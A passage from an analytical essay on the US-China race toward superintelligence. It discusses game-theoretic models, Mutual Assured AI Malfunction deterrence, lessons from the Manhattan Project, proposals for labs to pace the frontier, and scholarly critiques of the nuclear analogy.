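But the conclusion depends on these values, which nobody can measure. Leaders who are confident that their scientists can control superintelligence may prefer racing alone to any other outcome, which turns the race back into a prisoner's dilemma. One of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how restraint can fail. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it goes ahead, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building it if the United States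 does not. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead unless it could get China's chance below 10 per cent.

The model that fits can also change over time. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives nuclear weapons as an example. Suppose that building bombs costs a state 1 point, and that a state with the only bombs can take 2 points from its rival. Building them is always the better choice, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But deciding whether to use them against a rival that can retaliate is a stag hunt, which is another name for the trust dilemma. If AI follows the same pattern, agreement will be hardest while both sides are still building.

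Trust would also require a way to check on the other side. Arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to be an easier case, because a project would need the very largest data centres, which are easy to see and to distinguish from those used for ordinary civilian AI. This argument has become less convincing as companies have built more huge data centres for commercial use. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

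### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence. It calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, however, states would attack before a rival finished its project.

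The attacks would get gradually more serious:

1. Spies watch the project.
2. Agents secretly sabotage it, for example by spoiling a training run or cutting a data centre's cables.
3. The attacker openly uses cyberweapons against the data centres.
4. It destroys data centres or their power supply with missiles or other physical attacks.
5. It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

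Starting with small attacks gives the other side a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether stronger ones are necessary. The same logic applies to whichever country is ahead. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes a scenario in which Beijing is on the verge of superintelligence and the United States threatens cyberattacks to stop it. Russia might have even more reason to attack than China or the United States, because it has little chance of building superintelligence first.

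MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation that states keep their AI projects visible and vulnerable, discuss what would provoke an attack, and build data centres away from cities. This is nearly the opposite of the fortified American project that Harris and Harris describe. If the forecast is right, a rival could take such a project as a sign that the United States was preparing to dominate it.

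In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely the forecast is to come true. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these probabilities gives the forecast about a 25 per cent chance.

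These are one analyst's guesses. They also include a 17 per cent chance, which the total does not show, that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not back down. On these figures, deterrence would fail in the most dangerous way two-thirds as often as it worked.

### Would rivals know when to act?

A state can sabotage a project in time only if it knows roughly how close the project is to succeeding. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold writes that American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or they might miss a new algorithm that needs few chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised officials in Washington in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less than its American competitors.

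The CIA expected the Soviet bomb nearly four years later than it came, which suggests that the second mistake is likely. American aircraft detected the test, but a state that wants to sabotage a project has to find out before it succeeds.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest treating fully automated AI research as the signal to attack. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, thinks this would leave too little margin for error. An AI good at ordinary programming is also useful for AI research, so a lab could approach full automation gradually without ever clearly reaching it.

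Inspections would help, and the MAIM paper suggests that states could demand them by threatening sabotage. The MIRI essay objects that this is circular, since a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. The state could threaten something else, such as an attack on targets unrelated to AI, but that would be far more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise limit. Nobody knows exactly how severe a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be for the United States to retaliate, and no rival has tried to find out. This is a fair answer about threats, but it does not help a government decide whether to carry one out. Vague limits are most useful when a rival has good reason to stay far from them, but an AI company has a strong commercial incentive to approach this one.

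### Would sabotage work, and would anyone believe the threat?

Harris and Harris say that a cheap attack could disable a data centre for at least six months. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the largest data centres produce so much heat that moving them underground would be hard, and that reinforcing them against attack would take time away from competing.

Stopping a whole country's AI development is much harder. The MIRI essay notes that developers can restart a spoiled training run from the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the author had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but never stopped either. Katzke and Futerman cite another war game in which the countries that were behind regularly went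 to war. These games are weak evidence about real governments, but they show that informed players do not always reach a stable balance.

Sabotage that delayed an American project by six months could still remove most of the American lead, because the average gap between American and Chinese models is only slightly longer than that. But a state might then protect its projects better. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

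Such threats may be hard to believe. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that America's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Mutual assured destruction is also much clearer than MAIM, because a missile attack is unmistakable, its source is usually obvious and the victim can still strike back.

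Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM depends on prevention, so the attacker doesn't need to be identifiable or able to strike second. They compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is weak in the most important respect, because Iran could not answer an attack with nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both could.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also argue, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a state that stops its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. MAIM would therefore have to include some reward for stopping. Delaney thinks China might agree to limit its own work in return for an American slowdown, which would make it easier for Washington to back down.

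In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy also relies on making the AI industry more resilient. If a country could lose several data centres without falling far behind, its rivals would be less tempted to attack them, but the threat on which MAIM depends would also be weaker.

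### Why nobody attacked the Manhattan Project

The United States spent three years building a weapon that other countries had reason to fear, and none attacked the factories. Secrecy, distance and alliances each explain part of this.

Germany's leaders had decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, so they had little reason to look for an American one. Even if they or the Japanese had known about Oak Ridge and Hanford, their bombers could not have reached the plants. The Soviet Union knew a good deal about the project from its spies, but it was fighting Germany alongside the United States, and copying the bomb was far safer than attacking its ally. Soviet leaders also felt little urgency before Hiroshima.

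The Allies repeatedly sabotaged the heavy water plant in Norway that supplied the German project. They knew about the plant, could reach it, and were already at war with Germany. This is the closest wartime case to MAIM, and it shows that states will sabotage a rival's project when they can. It also shows that they can badly misjudge that project, since Germany had no full programme to stop.

Secrecy would protect an AI project today much less than it protected the Manhattan Project. Labs sell their models and announce their data centres, so a rival would know that a project existed, though it might not know how good the newest model was. Anthropic's staff used a version of Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it. If AI research sped up enough, a project could make decisive progress unnoticed in that time.

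Distance would not protect the project much either. Hackers can work from anywhere, and missiles can cross oceans. The most advanced chips also come mainly from Taiwan. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks China's most obvious way to pre-empt the United States would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait. China might not need to invade, because it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave the Americans to decide whether to fight over it.

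The United States and China are not allies, as the United States and the Soviet Union were during the war. But both have nuclear weapons, which no country had in 1942, and an attack on American data centres would be an attack on a nuclear power. Truman's government did not attack the Soviet bomb project even when it had the only atomic bombs, and attacking a country that has nuclear weapons is much more dangerous.

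China also has the Soviet Union's other reason for restraint. Its labs are only months behind and can learn from American models and published research, so it has much less to lose by following than by fighting. That may be the main reason nobody has bombed a data centre to stop a race to superintelligence.

This protection depends on the lead staying small. If Chinese leaders concluded that they could no longer catch up, copying would stop being a good alternative to sabotage. A decisive lead is therefore much more likely to provoke an attack than the leads labs have held so far, unless it grows too fast for anyone to notice.

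### What a lead would be for

Some people, including Aschenbrenner, want a lead so that they can slow down later and make sure that superintelligence is safe. Others want to bargain with it. In a 2024 essay that Mateusz quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain military superiority through AI and share the benefits with countries that support it.

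In May 2026 Anthropic called on American policymakers to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China, according to Ferguson. It expected tighter chip restrictions to give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average, so the proposed lead would be roughly two to three times as long. A longer lead might allow more time for safety work, but it would also give China more reason to act before the gap widened.

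AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* doubts that whoever wins the race will have much of a lead or will choose to use it for safety. The first doubt fits the labs' record, since the typical top model keeps its place for seven weeks. The second is harder to test. Anthropic did wait nine weeks between announcing Mythos Preview and releasing a similar model to the public, but a lab can delay a release while still using its best model to build the next one, which would lose it some revenue but none of its technical lead.

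In late 2026 the heads of the leading labs proposed that they slow down together. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

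A law that applied to every American lab would let each of them wait without falling behind the others, but it would not bind Chinese labs. Three waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to six to nine months, about as long as the whole American lead. The lead might shrink by less than that, because Chinese labs learn from American models and would probably slow down somewhat too.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal, which The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Labs would agree on limits to how far AI could exceed human ability, and could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

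Their suggested measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it could also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. This is the problem of the unclear threshold again, though cooperating labs can at least compare their figures openly, whereas a foreign spy agency has to guess them.

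### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A goes further and gives up the idea of a single leader. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The countries also accept what the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction. The AI Futures Project recommends this course but does not expect it to happen.

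Plan A combines the main ideas of the two earlier proposals. Public research would give each country evidence that the others were holding back, which is what a trust dilemma requires. As under MAIM, everyone's chips would be vulnerable, which would discourage countries from breaking the agreement. If several companies had equally good models, no small group could use the only superintelligence to take power.

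Publishing everything would also help cheats. A secret project could use the world's best algorithms and would need only enough chips to run them. The agreement would therefore depend on finding hidden chips, and a cheat would need fewer chips as the public algorithms improved.

Both governments would also have to want the agreement. Ferguson thinks China should welcome arms control now because it is behind and vulnerable to American pre-emption, whereas the Soviet Union negotiated seriously only after it had caught up. But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and it rejected the Baruch Plan. Plan A would be easier for China to accept than the Baruch Plan was for the Soviet Union in one respect, because China would gain access to American research and would not have to trust the United States to give up its monopoly later. The same terms would make it harder to win support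 for the plan in Washington.

Timing may be a greater difficulty. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, two years before the agreement in its scenario.

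## Is AI the kind of technology that a bomb was?

People who argue for racing, sabotage or arms control in AI all draw on nuclear history. Several scholars think this is a mistake because AI, unlike a single-purpose bomb, does thousands of things. Their objections to the comparison are strong for today's AI but weaker for superintelligence, which might give its first owner an advantage as sudden as the bomb's, though nobody knows whether it would.

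### Building something nobody understands

In 2019 the historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina argued in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the wartime project was good value for money because the hard science was already done. By 1942 physicists had studied atoms and nuclei for about half a century, and most of the remaining problems were in engineering. Nobody understands the principles of intelligence that well, in machines or in animals, so Martin and Halina thought a crash programme to build it would be a much riskier investment.

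Progress since 2019 has weakened this as an argument about whether money can produce capable AI. Labs have made their models far better through added compute and trial and error, without a theory of intelligence. In October 2026 two labs used their models to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, although nobody can fully explain how such a model reasons. Engineers had likewise been building steam engines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a theory of them in 1824.

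The physics of the bomb was also less settled than Martin and Halina suggest. The National Academy's estimate of the uranium needed was very wide, and plutonium surprised the physicists late in the project. But the Academy's committee knew exactly which measurement would narrow its estimate, whereas AI researchers have no such precise guide. They can guess a future model's average test score by extending a trend line, but they can't predict this way which new abilities it will have or whether it will follow instructions. The lack of a theory is therefore a more serious problem for controlling superintelligence than for building it.

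Martin and Halina's second point has held up better. The wartime project had one well-defined problem, and after the test in New Mexico everyone involved knew they had succeeded. Researchers still do not agree on what would count as AGI.

Martin and Halina also thought the Manhattan Project had an unusual concentration of experts, money and fear. AI experts are still scattered among competing companies. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Money is no longer a difference. Martin and Halina estimated that the Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money, and thought the whole world might invest that much in AI over several decades. In 2025, spending on AI infrastructure alone was more than ten times the project's cost.

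They doubted that any fear about AI could match the fear of a Nazi bomb. Since then, leading AI scientists have signed a statement that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But unlike the fear of a Nazi bomb, fear of AI itself is a reason to slow down rather than hurry.

Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison. It started in the private sector and grew piecemeal, while people argued about what form it should take and who should control it. It needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

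### Inventing first or spreading fastest

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding classes AI with electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that has many uses and brings benefits as it spreads through an economy. In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that the country that gains most from such a technology is the one that adopts it most widely, wherever it was invented. He argues against the theory of leading sectors, described in an IMF (2024) review of the book, in which a country rises by being first to use a disruptive technology in a few key industries.

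The table pairs the usual examples, which Ding listed in an interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), with his own explanation of who came out ahead.

| Period | Leading sector | Ding's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Cotton textiles in Britain | Britain had more mechanics who could put iron machinery to work in many trades |
| Second Industrial Revolution | Chemicals in Germany | The United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through more of its industry |
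| Late twentieth century | Cars and consumer electronics in Japan | The United States spread computers more widely, and Japan did not overtake it |

The second case is the hardest to reconcile with a strategy of winning by inventing first. The United States was not the world's scientific leader before 1914, but it trained large numbers of engineers who could use the new machines.

If AI follows this pattern, owning the best model does little for a country whose companies, hospitals and armed forces cannot use it well. An early lead of a few months also looks unimportant if the technology takes decades to spread. A lab that kept its best model to itself would give up the main way such technologies have made countries powerful. On Ding's theory, China's "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry and public services is more sensible than a race to AGI.

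One reply is that earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to do all the work of adapting to them. Companies had to redesign their factories around electric motors and train people to run them. AI that could do an engineer's job could do much of the redesign itself, and a country with enough chips could run many copies at once. People have taken up AI quickly. Klyman and Piliero point out that ChatGPT had 100 million users within months. But it is much easier to try a chatbot than to reorganise a hospital or an army around one.

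Ding's cases also show only which economies pulled ahead over several decades, so they cannot rule out a much shorter contest in which one country uses AI to disarm another before either economy has changed much.

### Most military technologies never needed a Manhattan Project

Armed forces depend on electricity, steel, jet engines and computers, but governments did not take over the industries that make them. The military is one customer among many, and often not the largest. It protects its secrets by controlling the last few steps of production. Anyone can buy electricity, but a rival that wants to build a B-2 bomber also needs the blueprints and engineers who understand them. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government oversaw nearly every step, from the ore to the finished bomb.

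This is a good argument against Aschenbrenner's prediction that the American government will take charge of the leading labs, and it could hold even if he is right about how fast AI will improve. If a model is an input like electricity, the armed forces can buy it from a company, combine it with their own data and tools, and keep those secret. Aschenbrenner himself stressed how much such additions can matter. By his figures, GPT-4 alone solved about 2 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, and Devin, an agent that gives a model tools, raised this to between 14 and 23 per cent.

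The argument gets weaker as models need fewer additions to become weapons. Turning a model into a fleet of drones still requires factories. Hacking requires much less, as Claude Mythos Preview showed, and a spy who stole that model would have most of the weapon. The government would then have a strong reason to guard the model itself, although it might not need to own the lab. The government has already made Anthropic withdraw two models without taking over the company.

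### Having a bomb and having better AI

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the Georgetown University researcher Lauren Kahn argue that the two technologies also differ in how their value grows. They call the value of a nuclear weapon binary, because a country either has one or does not, and even a crude old bomb changes how other countries treat it. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as evidence of how much a first bomb matters. They consider the value of AI continuous, like that of engines or aircraft carriers, because it depends on how well the AI performs, and merely having some means little.

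The American monopoly does not fit the binary view very well, because the Harmon committee doubted that even 133 bombs would make the Soviet Union surrender. A first bomb is probably more useful to a country that wants to deter an invasion than to one that wants to make a strong rival obey.

A continuous advantage can still be dangerous. A small nuclear power can deter a large one with a few old bombs, because losing even one city would be terrible. A country with last year's AI might have no such protection if this year's AI could defeat last year's. Klyman and Piliero count this as a difference between the technologies, since only AI has advantages that do not level off. The danger of a lead in AI therefore depends more on whether an older system can still defend against a newer one than on how smoothly capability grows.

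Horowitz and Kahn also argue that it is harder to keep others from getting AI than the bomb, because AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have taken many into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. They are right, but uranium was harder to control than the comparison implies. Chip controls will probably delay rivals without stopping them, as Groves's uranium purchases did. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can gain time, and they think governments should decide how to use it.

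### What would show that AI acts like a single weapon?

The arguments from Ding's theory, the history of military industries and continuous value all depend on AI remaining a tool that many people use for many purposes. Superintelligence might be different. Horowitz and Kahn concede that it could have a binary effect by giving its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. The Modern War Institute describes a "wonder weapon" that would make the nuclear comparison convincing, one that could get past an enemy's cyber defences and disable its command systems.

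Some evidence could show in advance whether AI was moving in that direction:

- In exercises, a defender with a six-month-old model nearly always loses to an attacker with the newest one, even when the defender has more computers.
- A model can carry out a whole military or scientific project without people adapting it to the task.
- The time from designing a weapon to having thousands of them falls from years to weeks.
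- AI makes its owner's research much faster, while labs without access to that AI continue at their old pace.
- A lab or government keeps its best model to itself for a long time because it expects to gain more by using it alone than by selling it.

None of these would be proof. For example, a lab might keep a model to itself because it was unsafe. The first is probably the most informative, because it directly tests whether a small lead in capability decides a conflict.

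So far the evidence mostly favours the critics. Labs usually sell their best models within weeks or months. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Hacking comes closest to the single-weapon picture, but defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

The Modern War Institute expects a similar contest over nuclear forces. AI might help an attacker find submarines by detecting tiny changes in water temperature. It could also help the defender by running many underwater drones that imitate a submarine's signature, so the attacker would not know which contact was real. Any decisive advantage might therefore be brief and hard to recognise while it lasted.

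### Recognising the threshold

The first atomic test showed within seconds that the bomb worked, and the bombing of Hiroshima made this public. Superintelligence may have no equivalent demonstration. The Modern War Institute expects people to accept only gradually that superintelligence exists, especially if it does not resemble human intelligence or is useful in unfamiliar ways. Even plain evidence can take time to persuade a government, as it did in Washington after the Soviet test of 1949.

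This would make it harder to turn an AI lead into power. A threat works only if the other side believes it. A country can test one atomic bomb to prove that it can build them, and the next bomb will work just as well. But if it demonstrates a cyberweapon, its targets learn which flaws to repair. The owner of a superintelligence might therefore have to choose between hiding its advantage, in which case nobody would give way to its threats, and revealing the advantage and losing some of it. A system that could find new flaws faster than anyone repaired them would avoid this problem.

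Governments also have reason to be careful about what they claim, because the threshold is uncertain. The Modern War Institute suggests that American officials should tone down talk of AI wonder weapons, because such talk could worsen a nuclear competition with two rivals at once. A state might respond to these claims even if nobody had built a superintelligence.

### Investors and chief executives

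Two critiques from the autumn of 2026 focus more on who builds AI than on what it can do. The economic historian Adam Tooze thinks the comparison with the Manhattan Project, which the White House has used for its Genesis Mission, is falsely comforting. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), an issue of his newsletter Chartbook, he argues that people tend to pick historical analogies with bearable endings, and so talk more about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima.

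Tooze's main objection is about political economy. In a column for the *Financial Times*, he describes the Manhattan Project as a model of government industrial policy run by technical experts. AI grew out of the commercial technology behind search engines and online advertising. Big technology companies first paid for it with their own cash, but the AI race has since tied it to Wall Street. Its leaders are business people with enormous conflicts of interest, so when they warn of disaster and ask for regulation, many people suspect them of trying to protect their market. The newsletter quotes him as saying that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" pay for today's dangerous technologies.

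Tooze also cites his colleague Esteban Actis, who observes that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash and thinks that halting the AI boom in 2026 would bring down the American economy. The claim about the economy may be too strong, but the difference is real, since the Manhattan Project had no shareholders. This difference is a serious problem for anyone who hopes, as Aschenbrenner does, that the leader will use its lead to pause. A company that paused for six months would have to explain itself to its investors, who also press it to sell its best models when keeping them secret might preserve a monopoly.

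Government projects can be hard to stop too. The Manhattan Project continued after the fear of a German bomb had gone. Tooze cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, who did their best to keep the money coming. The AI boom may resemble that later arms industry more than it resembles Los Alamos.

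Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Gibbons thinks three parts of the analogy deserve more scrutiny: the Manhattan Project framing, safety, and command. The comparison is partly useful for command, in Gibbons's view. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly consequential decision to release a model. The harm from a model is less direct because it comes later, when other people misuse the model.

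Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and Gibbons sees similar concern about the power of AI executives. Gibbons wants the government to have time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A race to AGI would leave the government less time and space, no matter who was in command.

### How an imperfect analogy can help

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, defends the nuclear comparison without denying the differences. For the review of 43 works, Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the wider web for English-language papers and reports, then followed up their references. Each work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. Hatz sorted them into four problem areas:

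- **Early development.** These works study the years around the first bomb, especially the attempts at secrecy and international control.
- **International security.** These apply ideas such as deterrence and control of scarce materials to competition over AI. One model found that spending on safety can increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
- **International institutions.** Many of these ask whether AI needs a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. Most stress how much harder it is to inspect software.
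- **Domestic safety rules.** These borrow from the regulation of nuclear power, in which an operator must show that certain risks stay below a set limit. Some also look at who should pay after an accident.

Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, and sometimes because they differ. If inspectors can find uranium but not a file of model weights, a copy of the nuclear inspection system will fail, and the reason it fails suggests looking for chips instead. The Baruch Plan is a warning against agreements that lock in one country's lead. Cold War theories give researchers precise terms for describing a rivalry, and the radical proposals of the 1940s make it easier to discuss equally radical ones for AI.

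The way Hatz chose the works made a favourable result more likely. The review left out works that discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case closely, and works that made no recommendations about AI, so it probably missed many people who had considered the comparison and rejected it. Its conclusion is still persuasive for governance, where a government can learn even from a policy that would not transfer. It is less persuasive for forecasting. Anyone who expects an AI lead to last for years because the American atomic monopoly did is assuming that the two technologies are alike in the ways that made the monopoly last, such as the time a rival needs to build factories.
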